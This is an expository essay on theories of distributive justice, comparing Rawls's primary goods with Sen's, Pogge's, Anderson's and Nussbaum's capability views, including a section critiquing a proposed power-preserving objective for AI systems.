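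Rawls hopes that this ideal can win an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for reasons from their own doctrines. A Catholic might support liberty of conscience because she thinks faith must be free, while a follower of Mill might support it because he values individuality. In a 1998 letter, Rawls wrote that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council, and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, can support a constitutional democracy, but that fundamentalism cannot. He says political liberalism does not engage with people who reject constitutional democracy altogether.

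This reply answers the charge that primary goods presuppose a theory of the self. It is less effective against the surfer's objection, because democratic culture contains several ideas of citizenship. Rawls concedes that the culture is ambiguous, and that the idea of fair cooperation must be justified by how well the resulting principles fit our considered convictions. Someone who thinks citizens own the earth in common could start from the same culture and conclude that the surfer should be paid.

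People who share a culture may also disagree about who is a citizen. In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel asks how Rawls can oppose slavery, and so distinguish his position from that of Stephen Douglas, without presupposing a comprehensive moral view. Douglas, a senator, wanted national politics to set aside whether slavery was wrong. Rawls can point to the equality proclaimed in American founding documents, but he then has to explain why those words should prevail over the practices that contradicted them.

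Rawls's argument starts from a democratic culture in which citizens already regard one another as free and equal, so it lacks a starting point in a society where rights have always depended on religion or rank. Members of that society may still have good reason to accept primary goods as a measure of advantage, but Rawls's appeal to democratic culture does not give them one. A reformer there would have to argue that people ought to regard one another as free and equal, and many of her listeners would see that as another contested doctrine.

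## Sen's objection: equal goods do not give people equal freedom

Suppose the members of a society regard one another as free and equal, and their government secures the same primary goods for each of them. Amartya Sen objects that some of them will still have much less freedom than others, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods.

In his 1979 lecture, Sen uses the same example of a disabled man against both Rawls and the utilitarians. Rawls's rule of priority to the worst off gives this man neither more nor less because of his disability. Rawls had defended setting such hard cases aside, writing that they can "distract our moral perception" by making us think of people distant from us whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen accepts that this can happen, but replies that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

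Disability is only the most visible example of how people's needs differ. Needs also vary with health, longevity, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and even body size, since a large person needs more food and cloth. Sen says an index of primary goods might be quite a good way to judge advantage if people were much alike, but because they differ, judging advantage by these goods alone leads to "a partially blind morality".

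Sen thinks Rawls wrongly treats goods as advantage itself. In Sen's view, advantage is a relationship between persons and goods, and he finds an element of "fetishism" in a theory concerned only with goods. Utilitarians avoid this mistake because they value income for the happiness it brings, although Sen rejects happiness as the whole measure.

The word "fetishism" is a little unfair. Rawls never claimed that money was worth having for its own sake, and Sen himself observes that Rawls's reasons for listing the goods refer to what people can do with them. Sen objects that Rawls gives these reasons but still measures the goods themselves. Sen could therefore present his own proposal as an extension of Rawls's. He would compare people's "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, get enough to eat, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community.

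### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being nourished or taking part in public life. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person chooses to. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings she can choose from.

A conversion factor is a feature of a person or setting that affects how much functioning the person can get from a given amount of goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Sen's example of a bicycle, which provides transport to most people but not to someone without legs, even if she finds the bicycle delightful. Some conversion factors are personal, such as illness or pregnancy. Others are environmental, such as a cold climate, or social, such as the quality of local schools or the amount of crime.

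In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen put these ideas into symbols. Let *x*ᵢ stand for the goods that person *i* has, and let *c* be a function that turns goods into their characteristics. A bag of rice has a certain number of calories, for instance, whoever owns it. Let *f*ᵢ be one of the ways in which person *i* can use the goods. Her functionings are then

*b*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*c*(*x*ᵢ)).

Two people can have the same amount of rice, and so the same calories, and still differ in *b* because they differ in *f*. For example, someone with intestinal parasites gets less nourishment from each bowl.

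Most people can use their goods in more than one way and have some choice about which goods to get. Sen writes *F*ᵢ for all the ways of using goods that are open to person *i*, and *X*ᵢ for all the bundles of goods she could obtain. Her capability set contains every combination of functionings she could reach by choosing one of each:

*Q*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) = {*f*ᵢ(*c*(*x*ᵢ)) : *f*ᵢ in *F*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ in *X*ᵢ}.

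For income, Rawls compares people by *X*ᵢ, while Sen wants to include *F*ᵢ as well. Happiness is a further function of a person's functionings, *b*ᵢ, so she can be happy even when her functionings are poor. Understanding Society's *Sen on well being* (2011) quotes Sen as saying that *b*ᵢ can be turned into a single score only through another function, the "valuation function" *v*ᵢ, which assigns a number to each combination of functionings.

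Sen's formal distinctions are less clear in ordinary life. Keiding (2018), in *Capabilities and Nontrivial Indices of Health-Related Quality of Life*, illustrates them with a car: the car is a good, transport is one of its characteristics, moving around is a functioning, and the pleasure of driving is utility. But Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, says it is not at all clear whether literacy is a functioning or a capability. Sen also counts being happy as a functioning, so functionings overlap with utility. Clark, in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, asked ordinary South Africans what makes a good life and concluded that the distinctions between commodities, functionings and utility are less robust than Sen implies. These overlaps make surveys harder to interpret, but they do not affect the basic objection, which requires only that people get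 different things out of the same goods.

### Equal incomes, unequal sets

The wheelchair user and the salaried worker each have 20,000 a year, but the wheelchair user needs 6,000 of hers to get about. To work out their capability sets, suppose that decent food and lodging cost each of them 13,000 a year, and that each has an ageing father who needs 4,000 a year in support.

| | Worker | Wheelchair user |
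|---|---|---|
| Getting about | 0 | 6,000 |
| Decent food and lodging | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Supporting a father | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All of these together | 17,000 | 23,000 |

The worker can do all three and have 3,000 left. The wheelchair user can do any two but not all three. She can live decently and get about for 19,000, or live decently and support her father for 17,000. Every combination open to her is also open to him, and he has one that she lacks. We can therefore call her set smaller without deciding how much getting about is worth compared with helping a father.

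An extra 3,000 would let her do everything on the list, and an extra 6,000 would also leave her with as much to spare as the worker has. But the cost of getting about depends on the city as well as on her disability. If the council put in ramps and low-floor buses, so that getting about cost her nothing, her set would match the worker's without any change in her income.

Sen (1985) writes in *The Standard of Living* that "you could be well off, without being well." Two people with the same goods can differ in this way, but Rawls's index does not measure the difference.

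### Starving and fasting

Sen compares people by their freedom to achieve functionings, not by their functionings alone. Comparing functionings alone would be simpler, since it is easier to find out whether someone is undernourished than whether he could have eaten. But if undernourishment were the measure, a monk who fasts and a labourer who has no food could count as equally badly off. The monk can eat whenever he decides to. Sen thinks this freedom matters, so he puts the monk with other people who have enough food.

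Mohandas Gandhi's 1932 fast shows another reason to count people's freedom. Wells describes how Gandhi undertook to fast to death against untouchability and a British plan to give untouchables separate electoral constituencies. He was free to be well nourished, but he put a moral aim ahead of his own well-being. An official who judged his position by his weight would have overlooked that choice.

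A government that guarantees the capability to be nourished does not have to judge whether fasting is wise. It makes food available and lets a fasting monk refuse it. Sen can therefore claim a neutrality that he could not claim if he measured functionings instead of capabilities.

The example does not count against Rawls, however. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge points out that Rawls also looks at what people have access to, not at what they consume, so the monk's unspent income counts in full. Fasting gives us a reason to measure capabilities instead of functionings, but the case for measuring capabilities instead of goods has to rest on differences between people, such as disability and body size. In both approaches, it can be hard to tell what someone really has access to, as when a girl refuses food because her family has taught her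 that her brothers should eat first.

### Rawls on illness and disability

Rawls took up Sen's criticism in *Political Liberalism*, and Wells notes that he adapted his account of primary goods somewhat in response. Rawls starts by assuming that everyone has at least the minimum moral, intellectual and physical capacities needed to be a fully cooperating member of society over a complete life. People within this normal range still differ in strength and talent, but Rawls does not think that justice requires anyone to even out these differences. He relies instead on fair opportunities and priority to the worst off.

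Illness and accidents can push people below the minimum. Rawls leaves their needs to the legislative stage, when lawmakers apply principles already chosen in the original position. Lawmakers know how common various illnesses are and what it costs to treat them, so they can weigh health care against other public spending. They aim to restore people to full cooperation. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls adds that a person's share of primary goods includes the health care she can expect if she needs it. Two people with the same entitlement to care then have equal shares, even if one falls ill and her treatment costs far more than the other's.

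This answers part of Sen's objection, since a society with Rawls's principles would not leave sick people with only their equal incomes. But suppose that no treatment would help the wheelchair user, and that she has a job, pays her taxes and votes. She is already a fully cooperating member of society, so the aim of restoring people to full cooperation gives lawmakers no clear reason to help her, and she still loses 6,000 a year. They could count taxis and ramps as health care, but presumably they would do so because she cannot get about without them, which is Sen's reason for helping her.

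Sen also objects to the order in which Rawls deals with these matters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that disability is far from abnormal and that anyone who designs principles without considering it risks permanently excluding disabled people.

Pogge agrees with Rawls that we should measure goods, but he offers an argument from the original position that favours Sen. People in the original position know that they will want to succeed in whatever conception of the good they turn out to hold. Their success will depend on their health, energy and intelligence as well as on their income. They would therefore want goods to go disproportionately to people with poor natural endowments, so that nobody has both poor endowments and few goods. Pogge finds this argument powerful against Rawls, and he still defends goods as the measure only because he rejects the original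 position itself.

### Pogge's defence of resources

Pogge calls people who measure advantage by goods "resourcists", and he thinks a careful resourcist can allow for most of the differences on Sen's list. Someone who sells fast food in Alaska for $910 a month is worse off than someone who does the same job in San Diego for $900, because her coat and heating cost more than the extra $10. Pogge admits that resourcists, including Rawls, have overlooked this. They can correct it by subtracting the cost of the coat, as they would the cost of a uniform that an employer requires. They can also count safe streets and clean air among a person's resources, recognise that a pregnant woman needs food for her child as well as herself, and compare people over whole lives, so the different needs of youth and old age do not distort the comparison.

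Much disability has social causes. Some children grow up stunted because they had too little to eat, and drivers injure others on roads that the whole society built and benefits from. Pogge thinks that justice requires compensation in these cases and, more importantly, that institutions should stop causing the damage where they can. Sen partly agrees. Pogge quotes him as saying that someone may lose the same capability either because another person violates her freedom or because of an internal illness, and that an adequate theory of justice cannot ignore the difference.

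In other cases Pogge asks whether institutions treat disabled people equally. If a city's traffic signals can be seen but not heard, the city has designed its streets for sighted people and should make up for this, for example by giving blind residents free guide dogs. If the signals also make a sound, justice may not require the dogs, even if blind people still can't get around as well as sighted people. The same reasoning would help the wheelchair user as long as her high travel costs come from steps and high-floored buses.

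If a man needs twice as much food because of an inherited metabolism that society did nothing to cause or worsen, Pogge holds that the man has no claim of justice to the extra food. Others may still have stringent duties of humanity or solidarity to help him, and Pogge says it would be intolerable for a reasonably affluent society to let poor people with congenital health problems die untreated.

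Pogge argues that appeals to bad luck cannot settle whether this help is also a matter of justice, because both sides can make them. He imagines two young single workers who do identical work for the same wage. One is less able to turn money into valuable functionings, but we may still think it unfair to tax him less for that reason. If he protests that he did not choose to be this way, the other worker can reply that she did not choose her greater ability either and should not have to pay for it.

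He is right about that, but the example does not show that goods are the better measure. Much depends on why the first worker gets less out of his money. If he is blind and has to pay someone to read his post, many people would think it fair to tax him less.

### Ranking people in public

Pogge also worries about what a government that used capabilities would have to say about its citizens. Nobody thinks green eyes are better or worse than brown ones, and he hopes people can see human differences as a whole in the same way. We may envy someone's memory or hair, but few of us would trade all our features for another person's, and we have no agreed way to weigh a perfect memory against perfect teeth.

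Pogge argues that someone who claims compensation for a poor endowment has to present herself as worse endowed overall, because the people who would pay for it have limitations of their own. Many disability groups do not want that label, partly because they fear that officials who rate disabled people's lives as worse will also give them lower priority for scarce medical treatment.

The public must also be able to check the measure. Rawls favours primary goods partly for this reason, since citizens can look up their legal rights and one another's wages more easily than they can assess one another's abilities. According to Pogge, before officials could compensate people for their natural endowments, they would have to agree on which capabilities count, how to measure them and weigh them against one another, and how much different endowments contribute to them.

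Some of the necessary facts would be almost impossible to discover. If someone's work adds $20 an hour to the economy, nobody can easily tell whether the most she could add is $40 or $100. If the government paid less talented people more for the same output, she would also have a reason to hide her talent. Pogge concludes that even a large bureaucracy could not do all this approximately fairly.

These objections are serious against a scheme that grades every citizen and adjusts every income, but weaker against a short list of capabilities with a minimum level for each. For example, an inspector can measure whether a doorway is wide enough for a wheelchair, which may be easier than finding out a person's income.

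### Anderson's answer

Elizabeth Anderson's version of the capability approach has a short list of capabilities. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens in a democracy. Anderson sets a threshold for these capabilities and opposes compensating people for natural differences above it.

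Anderson would have the state provide free wheelchairs to people who need them to function as equal citizens. She also concludes that where a liberal state cannot end the prejudice against people who are shunned for their looks, it may do better to pay for plastic surgery. Pogge replied that the threshold does not remove the stigma, and he imagined her officials writing letters that begin "Dear Naturally Disfavored".

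The surgery is a real problem for Anderson, but the wheelchair need not be. A woman who applies for one has to show that she cannot get about without it. She does not have to mention her memory, looks or musical talent, so nobody needs to judge her endowments overall. Pogge's own remedy requires a similar disclosure, since a man who wants a free guide dog has to show that he is blind. Pogge's officials would tell him that the city had treated him unequally, rather than that nature had, which may be a kinder message. Anderson's officials could often say the same, because she too holds that many disadvantages come from how other people have arranged things.

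In her 2010 reply to Pogge, *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, Anderson argues that capability is objective enough to serve as a public standard of justice, while satisfaction is not. She prefers capability to resources because it concerns ends instead of means and deals better with discrimination against disabled people. She gives the example of drivers who use wheelchairs, who need wide parking spaces so that they can unfold the chair beside the car. Anderson thinks resourcists offer everyone the same standard package, and that no single "unbiased" parking space could meet these drivers' complaint.

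Cara Nine, reviewing *Measuring Justice* (2010), answers that a resourcist could standardise car parks instead of individual spaces, requiring every car park to have some wide bays. This seems right about parking, but she grants that standard packages, even customised ones, will never be as sensitive to people's different needs as help that begins with what each person can do.

Anderson's other example is stigma. A gay man may have the same rights and income as his neighbours but be able to do less with those goods because people avoid him. Anderson suggests that schools should teach tolerance and correct false stereotypes. Nine sees this as a resourcist solution to a problem that the capabilities approach identified, since public institutions would use their policies to create opportunities. Even so, someone who looked only at the man's rights and income might not notice the problem.

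### After the adjustments

Once resourcists add ramps, wide bays, guide dogs and health care to their list of resources, they and capability theorists recommend many of the same policies. They also use much of the same evidence. Pogge says that if many people above the international poverty line turned out to be malnourished, we would have good reason to revise the line. It is also hard to judge whether traffic signals treat blind people equally without asking whether blind people can use them to cross the road. Pogge accepts capabilities as a guide for choosing and correcting the list of resources, but he does not want officials to use capabilities as the measure.

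Capability theorists and Pogge still disagree about people such as the man with the unusual metabolism. A capability theorist who includes adequate nourishment on her list will say that he has a claim of justice to the extra food, while Pogge would provide it as an act of humanity. The man might receive the same meals either way, but with a claim of justice he need not ask for them as a favour, and he has grounds to complain if the government cuts them to pay for something else.

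The two approaches also require different information at the start. Nine observes that a resourcist must know which goods are available for distribution, and among whom, before she can say whether anyone's share is fair. Whether Iraqis have a fair share of oil, for example, depends on whether Kuwait's oil should be counted. A capability theorist can find that someone cannot get enough to eat before settling who owns what, although she must still work out who should help.

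Adjusting for disability also requires a decision about which functionings matter. The worker's capability set does not include living in a house of his own, and the wheelchair user's does not include getting about while also living decently and supporting her father. Sen can say that the worker does as much with 20,000 as most people could, while the wheelchair user can do less. But Pogge mentions people whose gift and passion is for an expensive musical instrument, and they too get less of what they want from an ordinary income. Anyone who would pay for a ramp but not a cello must hold that getting about matters more than playing music. Rawls suspected that a measure of this kind would depend on a comprehensive doctrine.

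## Comparing sets of options without ranking ways of life

Rawls had reason to suspect that Sen's measure would depend on a comprehensive doctrine. To compare two capability sets, an official has to know which functionings count and how much. Since a life consists of functionings, her answers would amount to a ranking of lives, and citizens with other doctrines would have no reason to accept it.

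Sen replied in *Justice: Means versus Freedoms* (1990) that Rawls was mistaken. A capability set reflects a person's freedom to choose between different lives, and valuing it does not require a doctrine that demands "one specific way of living". For example, a Catholic and an atheist can agree that a woman who may take religious vows or marry has an advantage over a woman whose family allows her only to marry.

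A measure can favour some ways of life over others without requiring anyone to adopt them. If officials gave music twice the weight of sport, nobody would have to play an instrument, but a town with an orchestra and no football pitch would score higher than a town with a pitch and no orchestra. Sen therefore needs either a way to compare sets of options without weights or weights that do not depend on a doctrine about the good life.

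Rawls agreed that "basic capabilities are of first importance", as Brooks (2021) quotes him in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*. He meant the capabilities that people have as free and equal citizens because of their two moral powers, and he said that the index of primary goods already took them into account. Kwarciński (2006), in the Polish article *Możliwości czy dobra pierwotne?*, draws on Rawls's unpublished "Reply to Sen" from June 1988. Rawls assumes there that people's needs are similar enough for an index of primary goods to be a fair basis for comparing them. A scientific measure of the full range of capabilities seemed to him impossible in practice, and perhaps in theory.

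Sen can meet the worry about doctrines and the worry about measurement together if justice needs fewer comparisons than Rawls supposed.

### When one set contains another

Suppose three cousins differ in the lives open to them:

- Ada can farm or teach.
- Ben can farm, teach or enter a monastery.
- Cora can farm or enter a monastery.

Ben can do everything Ada can do and one thing more, so we can say he has more freedom than she does without asking whether prayer is better than teaching. The same is true of Ben and Cora. But Ada and Cora each have an option the other lacks. Whether someone thinks Cora is better off than Ada will depend on whether they see monastic life as the highest calling or a waste. Rawls is right that we need weights to compare these two sets.

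In his lectures on the standard of living, Sen calls the reasoning that works for Ben a "dominance partial ordering". One life has a higher standard of living than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. The ordering is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked. Rawls's comparison of the director and the cleaner relied on the same reasoning.

Sen grants that dominance will not settle every comparison. But people who disagree about weights may still agree that some weights are unreasonable, and ruling those out can settle some of the remaining comparisons. Suppose officials score three people from 0 to 10 on their capability to be healthy and their capability to get an education.

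| | Health | Education | Score if health has 40% of the weight | Score if health has 60% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Eva | 5 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Finn | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Nobody here dominates anyone else. If citizens agree only that health should have between 40% and 60% of the weight, they can't say whether Dev is better off than Finn. But Eva comes last at every weight in that range, so a government that gives priority to the worst off can help her without ranking Dev and Finn.

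This is a substantial answer to Rawls, because many policies need only a comparison of this kind. But it requires some agreement on values. A scholar who cared only about learning would rank Dev last, and the method works only if the others can set the scholar's weights aside as unreasonable.

Dominance also assumes that more of a valuable thing is never worse. Sen admits in a note that the reasoning runs into difficulty if people value an object in some cases and disvalue it in others. A recovering drinker may prefer a town without bars, and the villagers who farm in common did not want the freedom to sell their shares. Sen thinks that such things are mostly good or bad for their effects, not in themselves, so we can often avoid the problem by evaluating the effects instead. His suggestion works for the village. If sales make common farming impossible, each household gains one option and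 loses another, so neither its old capability set nor its new one contains the other.

Comparing sets of options without ranking ways of life works less well for someone who objects to one of the options itself. A nun might think a vow she could never break would be worth more than one she could. When we say that the freedom to leave gives her more advantage, we take a view she rejects, though people of many different doctrines share it.

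### Who decides the weights

When sets cross and no agreed range of weights ranks them, someone has to choose the weights, and Sen does not think it should be a philosopher. He does not object to listing capabilities, but he opposes "one predetermined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by a theorist", in a passage quoted in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2016). A list that came entirely from theory would leave the public no say in what to include or why. Sen wants people to decide these things through public reasoning, and to be able to change their minds.

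Jansson finds two processes in this proposal. One takes place in institutions such as elections, a free press and open debate. The other is more personal, and requires citizens to examine their own actions and values in conversation with others. Sen thinks they need to do this because everyone sees the world from a particular position. From the earth, the sun and the moon look about the same size, and someone who didn't know their distances would wrongly conclude that they are. Likewise, a woman in a society that bans education for women may say that education has no value, because she has had to come to terms with the ban.

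Jansson argues that this procedure is itself perfectionist. Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about whether it is, and this commits him to the capabilities people need to take part. She also thinks his real aim is personal autonomy, which rules out other ways of settling what to value, such as relying on tradition, authority or religion.

Her argument is weaker against elections and open debate than against personal scrutiny. People who disagree still need to make decisions together, and they can accept a debate followed by a vote as fair without thinking that reflective people lead better lives. A nun who has promised obedience can vote on school funding. But if Sen also asks her to re-examine her obedience, he asks her to live by an ideal that her order may reject. He could drop this request, but he would then have less to say to the woman who has come to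 accept the ban on education.

Even a fair debate can produce weights that some citizens dislike. If most people in a town play football and few play the cello, music may get little weight. Rodewald's complaint about Rawls's index applies here too, since what counts as an advantage would depend on which plans of life were common. Cellists might have good reason to accept the result as legitimate, but it would not be neutral between them and the footballers. Sen may not mind this much. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) he asked whether imposing neutrality on theories of justice is feasible or desirable, and left the question open.

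### Counting the options

Counting looks like a way to rank crossing sets without any debate about values. Ada and Cora have two options each, so they are equally free, and nobody has to mention teaching or prayer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank sets in this way. The axioms are:

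1. Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets that contain only one option each offer the same freedom. Someone who can only farm is exactly as free as someone who can only pray.
2. Strict monotonicity: two different options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Independence: if we add the same new option to two sets, we do not change which of them offers more freedom.

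These conditions lead to counting. If one person can only teach and another can only enter a monastery, they are equally free by indifference. If both also gain the option of farming, they have Ada's set and Cora's set, and by independence they are still equally free. We can turn any set into another of the same size by exchanging one option at a time, and by the same reasoning no exchange changes how much freedom the set offers. So all sets of the same size offer the same freedom, as long as the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A offers as much freedom as B, and B as much as C, then A offers as much as C.

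To compare sets of different sizes, we first use strict monotonicity, which implies that someone who can teach or enter a monastery is freer than someone who can only teach. Adding farming to both sets gives Ben's and Ada's sets, so by independence Ben is freer than Ada. Ada is as free as anyone else with two options, so Ben is freer than all of them. The same steps work for sets of any size.

Pattanaik and Xu call the resulting principle "naive". Their theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who rejects counting must also reject at least one of these assumptions.

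Sen rejected the result, arguing that three options we think bad, awful and gruesome give us less freedom than three we think good, terrific and wonderful. If he is right, the indifference axiom is false. A man whose only option is a job he loathes is worse off than a man whose only option is a job he loves, and Sen thinks he is also less free. A defender of counting could reply that both men are equally unfree and one is just luckier. But then counting would measure a kind of freedom that leaves out much of why people want to be free, and it would be a poor measure of advantage.

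Sen's objection requires someone to decide which options are bad. If each person decides for himself, people with expensive tastes will count as having fewer good options than others, and people who have resigned themselves to hardship will count as having more. If officials decide, they will again have to judge which ways of life are better.

Independence is also doubtful when options resemble one another. The indifference axiom implies that someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If both are then offered a red car that is otherwise the same as the blue one, independence implies that they are still equally free, although the first can now choose between a train and a car while the second can choose only a colour. Later economists tried to repair this by measuring how varied a set is, but such a measure requires a judgement of how alike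 any two options are. People can disagree about this. An official may see little difference between two monastic orders, while a novice deciding which to join may consider that difference more important than anything else in her life.

### What counts as one option

The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing *Inequality Reexamined* in the London Review of Books, questioned whether there is anything definite to count. A company that introduces a new washing powder creates indefinitely many new choices, such as the choice between that powder and anything else one could buy. It also removes some, such as the chance to make an informed choice of powder without considering the new one. Since we can count choices in any way we like, Williams concludes, "Counting, clearly, will get us nowhere." Ada has two options if we count farming and teaching, but five if we separately count growing wheat,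 barley or oats and teaching younger or older children.

Williams reports that Sen replied robustly to his question, saying that any criterion can raise such difficulties and that we have to use good judgement in the actual circumstances. That is reasonable advice for a minister choosing between ramps and washing powder. But Williams adds that such judgements depend on how important the capabilities are, not how many there are, and that a capability is very often important because the functioning is. Being able to walk, for example, matters in the first instance because walking matters. Anyone who reasons this way needs a view about which activities are important in a human life, as Rawls said.

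Williams also doubts that measuring capabilities makes much difference where people agree. He thinks malnutrition and disease are so plainly bad that we would reach the same conclusion by looking at utility, resources or primary goods. Sen's measure gives different answers from the others in cases such as women's education and employment, but people dispute them, and Williams thinks Sen would need a theory of why some women fail to recognise their own capabilities.

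He overstates the agreement between measures. Neither income nor utility shows that Sen's cheerful disabled man is badly off, yet most people would agree that he is, whatever their religion or philosophy. So in at least some cases, comparing capabilities adds information without dividing people by doctrine.

### Power as a count of attainable goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective for AI systems that develops the idea of counting. Inspired by Sen's approach, they define a person's power as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The AI would tend to choose actions that increase people's power over the long term and spread it fairly. It would not try to work out what anyone wants, because people's goals change and their behaviour may not reveal them. Heitzig and Potham also avoid a list of fundamental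 capabilities, which they say is difficult to compile.

A goal, in their sense, is a condition that someone might want the world to be in, such as Ada's having a teaching post. The AI has a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had a given goal. For each goal *g*, it uses the model to estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would attain the goal, with a reduction for delay. Her individual power is then

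*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. The unit is the bit.

The formula follows from a set of axioms and a choice of unit. The "Neutrality" axiom requires that power depend only on how many goals are attainable to each degree, not on which goals they are. If Ada is certain to get a teaching post if she wants one and has a 50% chance of entering a monastery, swapping the two probabilities doesn't change her power. This resembles Pattanaik and Xu's indifference between farming and praying. When a person can attain *k* goals for certain, her power is log₂ *k*, so the formula then ranks people by how many goals they can attain.

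Another axiom, about risk, requires power to increase when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. A person who can attain two goals for certain then has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. If she can instead attain four goals with a probability of 50% each, she has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, she would have 1 bit in both cases.

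They prefer an exponent of 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can choose freely among four outcomes has 2 bits, and a person whose outcome is picked from the four by chance has −2 bits. The symmetry is elegant, but we can't infer from it how much security is worth in a life. A 10% chance of becoming a concert pianist adds 0.01 to the sum, while a certain job as a clerk adds 1. Someone who would gladly give up the job for the chance could object that the exponent favours cautious plans over daring ones.

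A larger problem is how to divide up the goals. Suppose Ada can be certain of attaining either of two goals, teaching and owning a house. Now replace owning a house with eight more specific goals, each to own a house in a particular style. The table ignores delay and uses ζ = 2.

| Ada's possible goals | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Teach; own a house | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Teach; own a house in any of eight styles, which she can choose | 1 + 8 = 9 | 3.2 bits |
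| Teach; own a house in any of eight styles, which chance decides | 1 + 8 × (1/8)² = 1.125 | 0.2 bits |

The finer description can change Ada's score even if nothing in her life changes. Her score rises from 1 bit to about 3.2 if she could always choose the style, and falls to 0.2 if the builder picks it at random. Whoever writes the list of goals therefore decides how much her choice of house matters compared with her choice of work.

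Heitzig and Potham allow for human error, so part of the increase may disappear when people find long menus confusing. Suppose someone is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. From a menu of nine she gets what she wants 56% of the time and has about 1.5 bits of power. From a menu of twenty she gets it 34% of the time and has about 1.2 bits. An AI with this objective might therefore decline to offer her another washing powder, but only because she might make mistakes, since the formula includes no judgement that washing powder is trivial.

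### Where the values enter

Treating all goals alike can favour some ways of life, even though the rule puts no conception of the good above another. If a developer lists eight styles of house and one religious vocation, the rule gives houses eight times the weight. Suppose someone has 1 bit of power because she is certain to achieve either of two goals, and the AI can add either the eight houses or the vocation. The houses would bring her to 3.3 bits and the vocation to 1.6, so the AI would favour the houses, although it had no opinion about religion. Hardly anyone, religious or not, thinks that eight styles of house matter eight times as much as a vocation.

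Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that having to specify a set of goals can lead to distortion through mistakes or manipulation, for example because some goals come in many more variations than others. One source they suggest is the knowledge of typical human aims that large language models have picked up in training. This would avoid the need for data about individuals, but ways of life that people write about often and in detail might then contribute more separate goals than those that leave few records.

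In an appendix, they consider removing the list and counting each possible state of the world in the AI's model as one goal. Nobody could then add goals to favour a friend or an industry. Suppose the model contains Ada's present state and two possible later states, one in which she teaches and one in which she owns a house. Ignoring delay, all three count as attainable goals, which gives her about 1.6 bits of power. If the model distinguishes eight styles of house, she has ten goals and about 3.3 bits.

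So the choice has moved from the list of goals to the model of the world. Every usable model leaves out most differences between situations, and the differences it keeps determine which goals count as separate. Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail among the things that could go wrong and that independent critics should examine. If an engineer chose the level of detail only to make accurate predictions, with no wish to favour any way of life, the measure would be neutral in aim. But she would still have no good answer for a novice who asked why the model distinguishes styles of house but not religious orders.

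Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are more likely to have. The number of house styles available would then count for less when the AI assesses a monk's options. But the AI would be relying on people's actual preferences, including those of people who have come to want less because their circumstances are bad.

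The way goals are divided also affects how the AI treats conflicts between people. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores so that losses to people with little power weigh heavily. At one setting of their formula, if four people have 1 bit each, no gain to three of them can make up for reducing the fourth to 0. This distributive rule can protect people only from losses that the measure registers. If Ada loses all chance of teaching, her power falls from 1 bit to 0 when owning a house counts as a single goal. When the eight house styles count separately, it falls only from 3.2 bits to 3, and the AI might accept her loss in exchange for a modest gain to someone else.

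The formula partly accounts for rivalry, because the AI estimates each person's chances given what others are likely to do. If two families might both try for the last house in a village, each has a smaller chance of getting it. But Heitzig and Potham did not investigate how far people can affect one another's power, and they call for game theory and empirical work on the question. Their results consist of informal predictions and proofs about small invented situations. An AI that helped a landlord negotiate, for instance, might increase his power at his tenants' expense, and its ability to detect this would depend on how well its model represents what the tenants could otherwise have done.

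## Nussbaum's list of central capabilities

If counting options cannot tell us who is better off, someone has to say which options matter. Nussbaum took on that task in *Aristotelian Social Democracy* (1990), arguing that governments should give every citizen access to the circumstances necessary for good human functioning. She contrasted this goal with liberal theories that aim at more wealth or welfare. In *Human Functioning and Social Justice* (1992), she defended the underlying claim that some functions are essential to any human life. She called her account a "thick vague theory of the good". González Esteban (2007), in *Una lectura actualizada de la ética aristotélica*, presents it as a renewal of Aristotle's ethics, and Brandão (2017), in *Um Longo Argumento Aristotélico*, traces it through four articles of the 1980s and 1990s.

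### Thick and vague

Nussbaum's theory is thick because it covers human ends in every area of life, from food and shelter to friendship, politics and play. Rawls lets each person choose their own ends and lists only the means he thinks everyone needs. Nussbaum (1988), in *Nature, Function, and Capability*, objects that this makes his theory "too thin" to guide distribution.

Her objection comes from Aristotle, who thought lawgivers should make it possible for anyone to live well. He criticised the reformer Phaleas for proposing equal shares of property without asking how property helps people to live. Wealth is useful in the way tools are, and too much of it can be a hindrance. Nussbaum concludes that Rawls's list includes wealth, though more of it is not always better, and omits the capabilities that make it worth having.

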